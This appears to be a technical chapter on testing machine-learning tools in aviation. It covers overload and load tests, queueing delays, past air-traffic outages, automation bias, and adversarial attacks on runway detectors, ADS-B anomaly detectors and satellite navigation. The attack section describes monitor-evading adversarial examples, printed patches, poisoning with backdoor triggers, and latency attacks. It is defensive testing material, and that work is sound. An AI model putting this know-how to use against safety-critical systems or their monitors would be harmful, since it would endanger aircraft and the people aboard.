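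Coupe and colleagues found that predictions of landing and take-off times at Dallas/Fort Worth performed consistently from late April to mid-September 2022, a period that included many kinds of weather but no winter. At nearby Dallas Love Field, construction closed a runway for most of that period. Predicting the runway became trivial with only one left, so they excluded Love Field from the comparison of runway predictions. A monitor that tracked only accuracy would have shown an improvement during construction and a sharp fall when the second runway reopened, even if the model had not changed.

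*Automatic Speech Recognition Benchmark for Air-Traffic Communications* (2020) trained recognisers on more than 170 hours of recordings and reached an average word error rate of 7.75 percent across four databases. This average does not show how much accuracy drops at a new airport, where accents, waypoint names and radio noise differ from those in the training data. Measuring that drop would require leaving one airport out of the training data and testing on it alone.

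None of these studies covers engines. A comparable test would train a model on data from before an overhaul and score it on data from afterwards, when new parts have changed what a given vibration level indicates. The maintenance log contains the exact date of the change, so it is easy to measure how quickly accuracy declines. The outcome is again hard to observe, because a mechanic who replaces a part after a warning also prevents the failure that would have proved the warning right. Inspecting the removed part for wear can recover some of that information, if the airline records the findings.

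## Testing under overload

A tool that stays accurate through months of ordinary traffic can still fail on a stormy afternoon if demand exceeds what its developers tested. Overload takes four forms, and a system can cope with one and fail under another.

| Overload | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| More traffic than in training | A sector fills with 25 aircraft, but the training data never had more than 20 | Add simulated flights in stages and measure the model's errors |
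| Late or missing data | A radar feed stops, or runs five minutes behind | Delete, delay or freeze part of a recorded input and measure the errors |
| A computer that misses its deadlines | A storm changes hundreds of flight plans at once | Send requests faster and faster and time the answers |
| People with too much to supervise | One traffic manager gets 28 alerts in an hour | Raise the number of alerts in a simulator and count how many wrong ones the staff accept |

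A thunderstorm could cause all four overloads at the arrival predictor. It makes sense to test each one separately first, because a combined test that fails does not show which overload was responsible.

### A load test, step by step

1. Engineers choose a baseline, such as the busiest hour of the past year, and write down in advance what counts as failure. For the arrival predictor, that could be an average error above six minutes, or more than 1 percent of answers arriving after half a second.
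2. They run the baseline, then raise demand in stages, for example to 1.25, 1.5 and 2 times that level.
3. They hold each stage until response times settle.
4. At each stage they record the prediction error, the response time, the share of missed deadlines and the workload of the people using the tool. For workload, they can ask staff for a rating from 1 to 5 every few minutes.
5. When a measure crosses its limit, they go back one stage and repeat the climb in smaller steps to find where performance falls away.
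6. They lower demand to normal and time how long each measure takes to recover.

Engineers can test the computer alone by replaying recorded flights at double speed. They can't test accuracy this way, because the aircraft would also fly at double speed. For that, they have to add flights, and because an added flight has no true landing time, a simulator must supply one. The accuracy results are then only as good as the simulator's model of how controllers handle crowded airspace.

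Some faults take far longer than an hour to appear. ERAM, the Federal Aviation Administration's system for high-altitude traffic, failed at the Washington centre in August 2015. AIN reported in *Eram Software Function Caused Automation Lapse, FAA Says* (2015) that a new function let controllers create customised windows, and the data they deleted from those windows stayed in memory until it reached the storage limit. A short test at high demand could easily miss a fault like that, so engineers should also run the system for days or weeks at ordinary demand.

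### Why delay rises sharply near capacity

Suppose a computer can answer 100 requests a second. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard result of queueing theory gives the average response time:

$$\text{average response time} = \frac{1}{\text{capacity} - \text{load}}$$

The formula assumes one processor and a particular random pattern, in which arrivals are independent and processing times follow an exponential distribution. Under the same assumptions, the share of answers that take longer than a deadline *d* is

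$$e^{-(\text{capacity} - \text{load})\,d}$$

| Requests per second | Average response time | Answers later than half a second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | practically none |
| 80 | 50 ms | 0.005% |
| 90 | 100 ms | 0.7% |
| 95 | 200 ms | 8% |
| 99 | 1 second | 61% |

Raising the load from 50 to 80 requests a second adds 30 milliseconds of delay, while raising it from 95 to 99 adds 800. At 80, the computer still has idle time to clear random bursts of requests, but at 99 it has almost none. A test that stopped at 80 would therefore miss the long delays that appear from 95, so the load should increase in smaller steps as it approaches capacity.

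When requests arrive faster than the computer can process them, the queue keeps growing. If a computer that can handle 100 requests a second receives 110 a second for ten minutes, 6,000 requests pile up, and the newest one waits a minute. The computer clears this backlog in five minutes if demand then drops to 80 requests a second, but takes 20 minutes if demand drops only to 95. Because recovery time depends on how busy the system normally is, the load test should end with a return to realistic traffic, not to zero.

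The arrival predictor could shorten its queue by discarding old messages about a flight when a new one arrives. This works only if the new message is complete, because discarding a message that the new one amends corrupts the data.

### Worst-case timing

Software on board an aircraft must respond in time every time, not just on average. Suppose the runway detector averages 10 milliseconds per frame but occasionally takes 50. A new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, so the landing system will sometimes be without a fresh answer. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, reviewers check the code's worst-case execution time, which is the longest the program can take on its processor for any permitted input. Engineers add the longest time the program may have to wait for other programs, and the total must be shorter than the deadline.

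The queueing formula cannot give a maximum delay, because it assigns some small probability to even very long delays. Designers of onboard systems instead remove the randomness. A camera delivers frames at fixed intervals, so if the detector always finishes within 30 milliseconds, before the next frame arrives, no frame waits, even though the processor is busy 90 percent of the time. With random arrivals, a 90 percent load would make the average response ten times as long as on an idle computer.

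A typical neural network of fixed size does the same calculations on every image, so its timing is fairly predictable. The variation comes mostly from the hardware, for example when other programs compete for the same memory.

Worst-case running time is harder to determine for models that take in a list of nearby aircraft. Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, explain that early models for keeping aircraft apart had a fixed number of input slots. A model with ten slots has a predictable running time but cannot process an eleventh aircraft. Newer models accept any number of aircraft and use attention to weigh how much each one matters. The common form of attention compares every aircraft with every other, so doubling the number of aircraft quadruples the number of comparisons. Such a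 model has no worst-case running time until its designers set a maximum number of aircraft, and they must then decide how the model handles traffic above that limit.

### Learned routing and separation in denser traffic

Researchers have tested several models at rising traffic density. Most of these models use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error in a simulator, guided by rewards and penalties.

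The experiment closest to a staged load test concerns aircraft on the ground. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning Framework for Taxiway Routing with Hierarchical Conflict-Aware Observations*, trained a model called CaTR to steer aircraft along the taxiways of a simulated Changsha airport. They took the busiest hour from two weeks of real traffic, 42 aircraft, and tested CaTR at that level and above it:

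| Traffic | Aircraft that failed to complete their route | Proximity conflict rate | Excess taxi time | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 × peak | 0.5% | 3.5% | 22% | 3.8 s |
| 1.25 × peak | 1.2% | 7.9% | 29% | 3.5 s |
| 1.50 × peak | 3.2% | 12.2% | 37% | 3.5 s |

CaTR's running time stayed flat while the failure rate rose sixfold, so a test of the computer alone would have found nothing wrong. Because there were also more aircraft, the number of failures rose about ninefold, from one every four or five hours to two an hour.

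CaTR still did much better than the alternatives. A standard shortest-path method failed for 18 percent of aircraft at normal peak traffic and 26 percent at 1.5 times the peak. A genetic algorithm, which improves a plan by repeated small changes, took 307 seconds at the peak and 428 at the highest density, and was the only method with an obvious timing problem. Zhou and colleagues stopped at 1.5 times the peak, where CaTR was getting worse but had not collapsed, and they did not lower demand again, so the experiment did not establish its breaking point or recovery time.

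Aziz and Wei trained a model to keep small air taxis apart by telling each one to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. They compared it with an older model built only on attention. The results below are for the type of airspace used to train the new model, where two routes cross at a random angle. Loss of separation means that two aircraft are within 5 nautical miles of each other, and the times are totals over all pairs of aircraft in a simulated episode.

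| Most aircraft at once | New model: loss of separation | New model: near-collisions per episode | Older model: loss of separation | Older model: near-collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 119 s | 0 | 108 s | 0.008 |
| 6 to 10 | 1,120 s | 0.008 | 1,771 s | 0.080 |
| 11 or more | 4,060 s | 0 | 11,727 s | 0.337 |

In light traffic, the two models lost separation for about the same time. The older model did much worse only in dense traffic, where it lost separation for nearly three times as long as the new one and had one near-collision for every three episodes. Some of the increase in both columns comes from the number of aircraft pairs, which rises from 10 with five aircraft to 105 with fifteen. The new model also traded efficiency for safety. Its aircraft were close to their desired speed 84 percent of the time in light traffic and 49 percent in the densest.

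The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the published averages imply that only about 225 of the 3,000 test episodes had more than ten aircraft at once. With no near-collisions in 225 episodes, the true rate could still be as high as one episode in 75. A load test should run most of its episodes at the highest traffic densities, but this one sampled traffic levels at random, so most of its episodes had lighter traffic.

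The number of aircraft is also a poor measure of load by itself. The new model lost separation for 79 seconds with eleven or more aircraft when three routes merged at one point, but for 3,626 seconds with seven or more when the routes were random. Changing speed is often not enough to separate aircraft whose paths cross at several places. An operator who took a safe limit of, say, 15 aircraft from the merging routes and applied it to the random ones would badly overload them.

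All of these tests stayed within the range of 1 to 20 aircraft on which Aziz and Wei trained the model, so they measure its performance in dense traffic but not with more than 20 aircraft.

Traffic can also become harder to manage when another operator's aircraft join it. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated two delivery companies flying drones over a suburb of Dallas, each using learned rules it kept secret from the other. The two fleets learned to keep safely apart, but the outcome tended to favour the fleet with better sensors and performance. A company that load-tests its model using only copies of its own drones would not discover this.

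*Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025) raises the possibility that a model learns one traffic pattern during training instead of how to handle traffic in general. Its experiments therefore varied demand and departure times, and the model still learned to perform well. An earlier paper, *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Quiet and Safe UAM Traffic Management* (2025), suggests combining a learned model with a limit on the number of aircraft passing through the airspace. Load-test results would be a sensible basis for that limit, which would keep traffic below the density at which performance drops.

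### AeroSense in surges and with missing aircraft

*Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AeroSense, a model built from eight months of data from one international airport. AeroSense forecasts how many aircraft will appear in a region of airspace during the next 15 minutes. It uses the current position, speed and heading of every aircraft in view, along with a few other details, whereas most earlier models extrapolate from past counts. It can therefore detect a wave of arrivals before the count rises.

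In the busier of its two regions, AeroSense was off by an average of 1.4 aircraft in the test period. During the morning surge between 8:00 and 10:00, its average error rose to about 2.0, compared with 4.0 and 3.4 for two models that use past counts. AeroSense probably lost little accuracy relative to the traffic, because its average error was about 4 percent of the traffic overall, and an error of 2.0 would also be 4 percent if the surge brought 50 aircraft.

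AeroSense adds up the contributions of all aircraft. When Wang and colleagues made it average them instead, the error in the busier region rose from 1.4 to 3.9 aircraft, because an average can look the same for 20 aircraft as for 40. These results are good evidence for performance at busy times. They are weaker evidence for what would happen if a nearby airport closed and diverted flights doubled the usual traffic, because morning surges happen every day and the training data contained many of them.

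Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of missing data by randomly deleting 5, 10, 20 or 30 percent of the aircraft from the test inputs without retraining. Errors rose for every model they compared, but most slowly for AeroSense. Deleting aircraft inside the controlled airspace reduced accuracy more than deleting aircraft outside it.

Random deletion is probably a milder test than a real failure. If a radar station goes down, all the aircraft on one side may disappear together, perhaps including the whole next wave of arrivals. Late data can be worse than missing data, because the picture still looks complete. AeroSense fills a gap with the aircraft's last known state, which was reasonable in the recorded data, where no gap lasted longer than 12 seconds. An aircraft flying at 230 metres a second covers 2.8 kilometres in that time, but if the whole feed froze for five minutes, it would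 be 69 kilometres from its recorded position. A test for late data should freeze the feed for increasing periods and check whether an alarm on the age of the data goes off before the forecasts become useless.

Computing speed is unlikely to be the bottleneck. AeroSense makes one forecast a minute, and each takes an average of 0.87 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. The computation in its attention step grows with the square of the number of aircraft, but even if each forecast took a hundred times as long, the card would be idle almost all the time.

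### Sector-capacity alerts

A sector-capacity alert warns traffic managers when forecast traffic exceeds a sector's limit. Wang and colleagues note that the International Civil Aviation Organization expresses capacity as the number of aircraft entering in a given period, and that EUROCONTROL also counts occupancy, the number inside at one time. If 40 aircraft enter a sector each hour and each stays 12 minutes, the sector holds 8 on average. If storms force detours that lengthen each stay to 18 minutes, the average rises to 12 with the same number of entries. An alert based only on entries would miss that increase in the controllers' work.

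AeroSense runs at the airport as a supplementary tool, and staff check its forecasts against radar and flight plans. Wang and colleagues reported its results for one day, 4 June 2026, when it made 1,440 forecasts. In the busier region it was off by 1.46 aircraft on average, almost the same as in the 2025 test, although nobody had retrained it. The error was largest, at 2.3, between 10:00 and 12:00, when traffic was heavy.

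They set the alert limit for each region at the level that traffic had exceeded 10 percent of the time in the previous week:

| Region | Alert limit | Alerts that were correct | High-traffic periods caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach area near the airport | 19 aircraft | 88% | 65% |
| Higher, busier airspace | 50 aircraft | 71% | 79% |

Much of this comes from small errors close to the limit. If forecast errors have a standard deviation of about 2 aircraft and the true count will be 52, the forecast falls below 50 and misses the peak 16 percent of the time. With the larger errors of the late morning, it would miss the same peak about 24 percent of the time. It would almost never miss a peak of 60. The misses may therefore be mostly harmless, but one day is too little to be sure, because each forecast shares 14 of its 15 minutes with the next and the day may have contained only a few separate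 peaks.

A limit based on last week's traffic detects periods that are busy compared with that week, which are not necessarily dangerous. If traffic grows steadily through the summer, the limit rises with it, so the number of alerts stays roughly the same while the controllers' work increases. An alert meant to protect controllers needs a limit based on how much work they can handle.

### Workload and automation bias

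The people who check alerts can also be overloaded. A traffic manager who needs two minutes per alert can check 30 an hour. If the queueing formula holds roughly for people, the average time from an alert to a finished check is 6 minutes at 20 alerts an hour and 30 minutes at 28. At the higher rate, a forecast that looks 15 minutes ahead would expire before the average check was finished. Treating repeated alerts about the same peak as one would reduce the load considerably, since AeroSense issues a new forecast every minute.

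Busy people keep up by checking less. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's answer instead of checking it oneself. It can lead a manager to reroute flights because of a wrong alert, or to overlook a crowded sector because no alert came.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested a closely related problem, complacency. Volunteers watched an automated system for failures while they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand. They missed more failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. When watching the system was their only task, they detected failures well. This suggests that people monitor a reliable tool poorly under a heavy workload, although a laboratory task for volunteers is only indirect evidence about professional controllers.

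In a load test, engineers can measure the effect directly by inserting wrong alerts into a simulation and counting how many the controllers accept at each level of workload. Detecting a rise in acceptance from 10 to 30 percent takes about 60 wrong alerts at each level. These must be mixed with correct alerts, because otherwise controllers would soon learn to distrust the tool. If one alert in five is wrong, roughly the rate on AeroSense's live day, the test needs about 300 alerts per level, which means many sessions with many controllers. The test should also include some crowded sectors for which the tool gives no alert.

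### Two outages and the capacity of the fallback

Two large air traffic failures show what load tests can miss. Both involved conventional software, not AI.

On 30 April 2014, ERAM failed at the Los Angeles Center. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2014), the cause was the flight plan of a U-2 spy plane, which entered and left the area several times and included no altitude. A controller typed in about 60,000 feet, but the system considered every altitude from the ground up. According to the FAA's statement to the pilots' association AOPA, the system instead assumed an altitude below 10,000 feet. In both accounts, the system had to check a very large number of routes for conflicts. This used so much memory that it stopped processing other flights and then restarted repeatedly.

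Controllers switched to a backup display and passed on flight details by paper and telephone. Los Angeles International Airport alone had 27 cancellations, 212 delays and 27 diversions, according to the Los Angeles Times (2014). A controllers' union official told Reuters that the centre was running again after 46 minutes, but Hampton (2014) testified to the US Senate in *Progress and Challenges in Meeting Expectations for NextGen* that the overload lasted about two hours. The FAA required flight plans to include altitudes and added computer memory.

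The trigger was a single flight that needed far too much computing, so a test that only added ordinary flights would have missed the problem. Load tests should also include the most complicated requests the system accepts. An attacker might send such requests on purpose.

When Britain's flight-planning system failed on 28 August 2023, the overload came after the failure. The system had received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that contained the code DVL, which stands for both Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software confused the two and calculated that the flight left British airspace before entering it. It then shut itself down to protect controllers from bad data. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and also shut down. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure*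 (2024) reports that both were down within about 20 seconds, and that the software had previously processed more than 15 million plans without this problem.

Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand at seven terminals. They could process about 60 an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. Flow managers therefore restricted departures, first to 360 flights an hour at 11:00, then to 60 at 12:20 and 30 at 13:00. The final limit was below the manual processing rate because staff also had to update the data for aircraft already in the air. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, but the review found no safety incidents resulting directly from it.

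The manual fallback had worked well for its usual job of correcting the few plans that the computer rejected, but it could not replace the computer. A fallback's record on small problems is weak evidence of how it will perform in a total failure. Disruption also increases the work, because airlines change their plans to avoid delays. A realistic test of the fallback should therefore start with a busy day's traffic and add extra plan changes.

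The fallback does not have to carry full demand to be tested, but flow managers need to know how much it can carry and for how long, so that they can reduce traffic before it overloads. The operator, NERL, estimated that manual entry at 80 percent of the computer's capacity would need about 200 more staff and £10.75 million a year, and would introduce more errors. The review panel agreed that this was not justified. NERL's system held four hours of flight data, but staff could keep those data up to date by hand for only about two hours.

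The test should also cover recovery. The faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue, so each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and shut down again. They solved the problem only with help from the manufacturer, whom they contacted more than four hours after the failure began. Engineers should test a restart with the queue that was there when the system failed, because a restart with an empty queue would not reveal this fault.

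PETA, the arrival predictor, depends on flight-time estimates from EUROCONTROL's existing system, which is also its obvious fallback. A flood of messages that slows the existing system could therefore disable both, so a load test has to run the two together on the same feed.

The runway detector's fallback may be a go-around, after which the aircraft must make another approach. At an airport with 30 landings an hour, ordinary go-arounds add very few approaches. But if every aircraft had the monitor from the earlier example, 35 percent of approaches would trigger a false switch to the fallback. If each switch led to a go-around, the airport would need about 46 approaches an hour to complete 30 landings. If controllers can handle only 40, the queue of waiting aircraft grows, even if pilots fly every go-around correctly.

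## Testing against deliberate attack

Load tests and damaged test images sample the conditions that engineers expect, so they are poor evidence of how a system performs against an attacker who searches for its weakest point.

### What the attacker can reach, know and want

Engineers begin by writing a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can reach, knows and wants. There are four main routes into an aviation model:

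| What the attacker can reach | Example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Altered pictures in a collection of runway images | Access before approval or before retraining |
| Radio signals | False aircraft positions or satellite-navigation signals | A transmitter within range |
| The scene before the camera | A pattern printed on or projected onto the ground | Access to the area around the runway |
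| The network or computer | Images or messages altered inside the system | A break-in or a dishonest employee |

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters, while in a black-box attack they can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Some attackers fall in between. They know roughly what kind of model it is and train a substitute, hoping that inputs that fool the substitute will also fool the real model, an effect researchers call transfer.

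An attacker may want to cause a false output, suppress a detection or make the system unavailable. Against the runway detector, this could mean a taxiway marked as a runway, a missed runway, or an answer that arrives too late to use. The false output is probably the most dangerous, because a missed runway or a late answer normally ends in a go-around. For collision avoidance, a suppressed detection is worse than a false output, because nobody may notice that the system has missed an aircraft.

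An attack can be designed to cause one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) points out that merely pushing a drone's predictions away from the truth gives the attacker no control over the result and may even make the drone fly better. The paper instead uses patterns meant to steer the drone where the attacker wants.

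### How an adversarial test works

The tester starts with an input *x* whose true answer is *y*, and searches for the change *d* that makes the model's error as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|d\| \le e} L(f(x+d), y)$$

Here *f* is the model, *L* measures its error, and *e* is the budget, the largest change the test permits. With white-box access, a program can calculate which change to each pixel would increase the error. The program makes a small change in that direction and repeats the process, keeping the total change within the budget. The tester does this for many inputs, measures accuracy on the altered versions, and repeats the test with larger budgets.

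Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, compared a standard object detector with one that they had hardened by limiting how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. On street scenes, an attack on the position of the detectors' boxes gave these scores, where 100 is perfect:

| Budget *e* | Standard detector | Hardened detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.8 | 76.8 |
| 1 | 27.5 | 70.4 |
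| 3 | 7.0 | 48.9 |

The hardened detector lost more than a third of its score at an attack budget of 3, but a test that stopped at a budget of 1 would have shown very little loss.

Random noise cannot replace this search. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks meant to make a detector report objects that were not there. On six frames, random noise left the average number of detections at about 7.5, while an optimised change of the same maximum size raised it to 10.5. Six frames is a very small sample, but the result is expected because random changes to different pixels mostly cancel out.

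Testing with only a weak attack can be just as misleading. *Adversarial Attacks against Deep-Learning-Based Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Models* tested a neural network that detects suspicious aircraft-position messages. On one flight, the network wrongly flagged 5 of 121 normal messages before any attack. A one-step attack raised this to 29, a repeated search raised it to 74, and a third attack that also used messages adjacent in time raised it to all 121. All three attacks had the same limit on how much they could change the messages, so a tester who tried only the first would have greatly underestimated the network's vulnerability.

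If accuracy stops falling as the budget grows, the search may be weak. With a large enough budget, the tester could replace the whole image, and no detector could find a runway in it. In *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks*, Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) attacked models that detect intrusions into networks of connected devices. The accuracy of their best hardened models fell from 99.3 to 98.5 percent at a tenth of the maximum budget, then stayed there as the budget grew. They explain that their search kept a change only if it caused an error by itself, so it never combined several changes that each seemed harmless. The steady accuracy therefore reflects the limits of the search and does not prove that the models can resist a stronger attack.

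### Why the test must include the defence

Suppose the runway detector has a monitor that calculates an out-of-distribution score *s* and raises an alarm above a limit *h*. If the tester attacks only the detector, many altered images may look unfamiliar, and the monitor will appear to stop the attack. But an attacker who knows about the monitor would look for images that fool the detector without raising the alarm:

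$$\max_{\|d\| \le e} L(f(x+d), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x+d) \le h$$

The tester should solve this second problem. If the monitor uses several frames, the tester has to attack whole sequences. The attack also has to account for any filter that cleans the image before the detector receives it.

After adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked images, testers can similarly choose the wrong model if they test only with the attacks used in training. Lébé and colleagues used the same method to train two detectors, one with the layer limits and one without, on everyday photographs altered by two kinds of attack. The detector without the limits did slightly better on those two attacks, but the one with the limits did better on four attacks not used in training, by up to 15 points.

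Researchers are starting to run tests in aviation-like settings using attacks adapted to the defence. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2025) tested a hardened object tracker against such attacks in a flight simulator and reported that the hardening still reduced their success rate.

### Altered images of runways

Lébé and colleagues also attacked detectors trained on runway images from the LARD collection. They used 1,000 test images and a budget of 1:

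| Aim of the attack | Standard detector | Hardened detector |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.1 | 94.8 |
| Change what the detector recognises | 2.6 | 22.4 |
| Move the box around the runway | 1.6 | 20.3 |
| Create false detections | 4.3 | 45.8 |
| Make the runway disappear | 16.0 | 47.7 |

Hardening barely lowered the detector's score on ordinary runway images, although it doubled the training time. On more varied everyday photographs, the hardened detector scored 56.6 without an attack, compared with 78.7 for the standard one. Runways may be an easier case because the detector has only one kind of object to find. Even so, a hardened detector that loses about half or more of its score under each attack would be unsafe to rely on if such attacks were possible.

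The budget was tiny for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Spread evenly, a budget of 1 changes each value by about a seventh of one brightness level out of 255. Random camera noise of one level per value would be about seven times as large, but it would do far less harm because it has no particular direction. An attacker could hardly make so precise a change by painting a runway, and would probably need access to the image data inside the aircraft.

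### Printed patterns on cars and aircraft

An attacker who can alter only the physical scene faces different limits. The change can be large, but it must stay within one area and still work when the viewing angle and light change. Researchers call such patterns patches.

Early aviation work tried to hide parked aircraft from detectors that use overhead images. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) found that digitally inserted patches much smaller than an aircraft could hide the whole aircraft, while noise patches of similar size had much less effect. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) developed patches meant to do the same in the physical world.

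Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested printed patches outdoors on three cars. They collected 7,351 frames at two sites, filming one from about 40 metres up and the other from a drone at about 60 metres. With a patch on the roof, the detector's average confidence that a car was present fell to 20 to 34 percent of its normal value, in sun and shade and with the cars moving or parked.

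The digital tests had favoured a different placement: strips around the car, which cut confidence by 86 percent, compared with 73 percent for a roof patch. Outdoors, with the strips in place, confidence was still 43 percent of normal in one test and 75 percent in another. A tester who relied on the digital ranking would have prepared for the attack that was weaker outdoors.

Some of the effect probably came from covering the roof. In the digital test, a random pattern there cut confidence by 29 percent, and the outdoor figures compare patched cars with bare ones rather than with cars carrying a random pattern. Woo and Lee conclude that adding simulated weather while designing the patches did not help, because confidence fell less. But the detection score, which measures whether the detector finds the cars, fell further with the weather-trained patches in every placement, so simulated weather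 made the attack stronger for an operator worried about missed detections.

These results do not apply directly to runways. The roof patch covered about one square metre, roughly an eighth of the car's area seen from above. A patch covering an eighth of a runway 3,000 metres long and 45 metres wide would be almost 17,000 square metres, larger than two football pitches. A much smaller pattern might be enough, particularly near the end of the runway, but only a test from an aircraft on approach could confirm this.

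### False aircraft-position messages

Aircraft broadcast their identity, position and speed through a system called ADS-B. The messages carry no proof of who sent them, so someone with a suitable radio can send false ones. In *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that change a value slowly to avoid the sudden jumps that are easier to detect. They altered real flight records by adding a further 82 feet of altitude, 1.9 knots of speed or one degree of heading with each successive message.

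Their best detector missed 1.0 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of normal data. They then tested it on an attack that was not in its training data, in which an aircraft appears to stand still in the air. The detector missed 5.6 percent of cases and raised false alarms on 3.6 percent.

These rates look better than they would in service, because three quarters of the data came from simulated attacks. If one sequence in 10,000 were an attack, a false-alarm rate of 1.2 percent would produce about 120 false alarms for each real attack, and controllers would soon stop believing the alarms.

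The detector takes 7.26 seconds to process a sequence. Ngamboé and colleagues compare this with the 5 to 12 seconds between radar updates, and note that it may be too slow where decisions are urgent. But the time an attack takes to become visible could matter more. The records have one entry every 10 seconds, so the false altitude is off by 1,000 feet after 13 entries, or just over two minutes. The detector works on sequences of 50 entries, which cover more than eight minutes, and by the end of one the error is 4,100 feet.

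Nobody adapted these attacks to the detector. A stronger test would vary the rate of change and look for the largest error that an attacker could build up without an alarm. The earlier experiment, in which false alarms rose from 5 messages to 121, used attacks designed against a detector, but the number of real anomalies that the network missed fell from 9 to 2. It shows how an attacker could make a detector useless by causing many false alarms, but not how well an attacker could hide a false aircraft.

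### Satellite-navigation spoofing

Aircraft normally take the position in their ADS-B messages from their own satellite-navigation receivers. If someone spoofs the receiver, the aircraft broadcasts a false position in a genuine message. An arrival predictor that uses the message then calculates the landing time from that false position. Checking who sent the message would not reveal the error, but comparing the position with radar might.

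Spoofing can also make the system stop using the runway detector when its camera and neural network are both working correctly. The ODD described earlier requires the aircraft to be within 4 degrees of the approach line, and the detector's monitor uses the satellite position to check this. At two nautical miles from the runway, a false sideways shift of about 260 metres would make a perfectly aligned aircraft fail the check. At the closest distance in the ODD, 0.08 nautical miles, about 10 metres would be enough.

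Engineers can test the response to false satellite positions without transmitting anything, by adding errors to recorded positions in software. They should include errors that grow slowly as well as sudden jumps. If the monitor raises an alarm when the camera and satellite positions differ by more than 200 metres, a jump of 300 metres triggers it at once. An error that grows by one metre a second reaches only 180 metres during a three-minute approach, so it never triggers the alarm. The undetected error does little harm if the aircraft steers by the camera, but it could be serious if the system averages the two positions.

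### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, someone alters the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) identifies this threat when several parties jointly train a runway detector, each on its own images. A frozen model is safe from new poisoning while in service, but each retraining gives an attacker another opportunity.

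The most troublesome form of attack plants a backdoor in the model, which then behaves normally until an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small mark in the image. Ordinary test images do not contain the trigger, so accuracy on the test set can stay high.

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) used software files, not flight data, to measure how much poisoning a classifier's training data helps an attacker. The attacker wanted the classifier to accept malicious files as harmless. Without poisoning, slight alterations to the malicious files worked on 78 percent of them. Adding 1,000 correctly labeled harmless files with the same alteration to the training data raised the success rate to 86 percent. The largest alterations worked every time without poisoning, so poisoning didn't help.

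A poisoning test should therefore compare how often the same trigger works on a poisoned model and on a clean one. Engineers can add a known number of altered examples to a copy of the training data, then train one model with them and one without. They also need to check the origin of the real training data, because a correctly labeled image can still be unsafe. For an arrival predictor, that means checking archived ADS-B records for periods of spoofing before training on them.

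### Inputs that slow a detector

A neural network of fixed size takes about the same time for every image, but the steps after it may not. Many detectors produce overlapping boxes around the same object and then compare them to remove duplicates. An image that produces thousands of boxes slows this step. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes one attack that increased the processing time for a single image tenfold. In another, poisoned training data made the detector slow down only when a trigger was present. A third attack changed 31 bits in the computer's memory and added up to 71.6 milliseconds, which is longer than two frames last at 30 frames a second.

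Newer detectors skip the step that removes duplicate detections, but Gu and colleagues found that this only moves the problem to the tracker, the program that follows each object from one frame to the next. A tracker compares every detection with every object it is already following. In one of their street scenes, the attack raised the number of detections from 7 to 40. If each false detection became an object to follow, comparisons would rise from 49 to 1,600.

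The tests ran on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles, with a deadline of 33 milliseconds per frame. When the attack could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255, the whole system with a commonly used tracker became 1.09 to 1.47 times slower, depending on the detector, and missed no deadlines. With changes of up to 32 levels, the worst combination became 13.5 times slower and missed every deadline. The detector itself took the same time throughout, so testing it alone would not have revealed the slowdown.

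Limiting the number of detections passed to the tracker restored most of the speed but also discarded some real objects. This loss should be smaller for a landing system, which needs to follow only a few runways, than for a system that looks for other aircraft in busy airspace. In either case, the worst-case timing analysis has to include every processing step after the network and use the largest number of detections the software allows.

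### Would an attacker have this much access?

Many of these tests assume an attacker who knows every parameter of the model and can alter the image inside the computer. An attacker with that much access to a landing system could probably change its output directly, without an adversarial example. The LARD results are open to this objection because the image changes were smaller than ordinary camera noise.

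Attacks also tend to weaken outside the laboratory. Quaranta (2025), in a thesis on hiding drones from detectors, found that published patches had limited effect on newer models. *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks* notes that distance makes a patch less effective by blurring it. Even a successful attack on a detector may not change what the vehicle does. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a driving study in which attacks meant to hide objects did not change the vehicle's behavior because they did not adequately account for how it moves.

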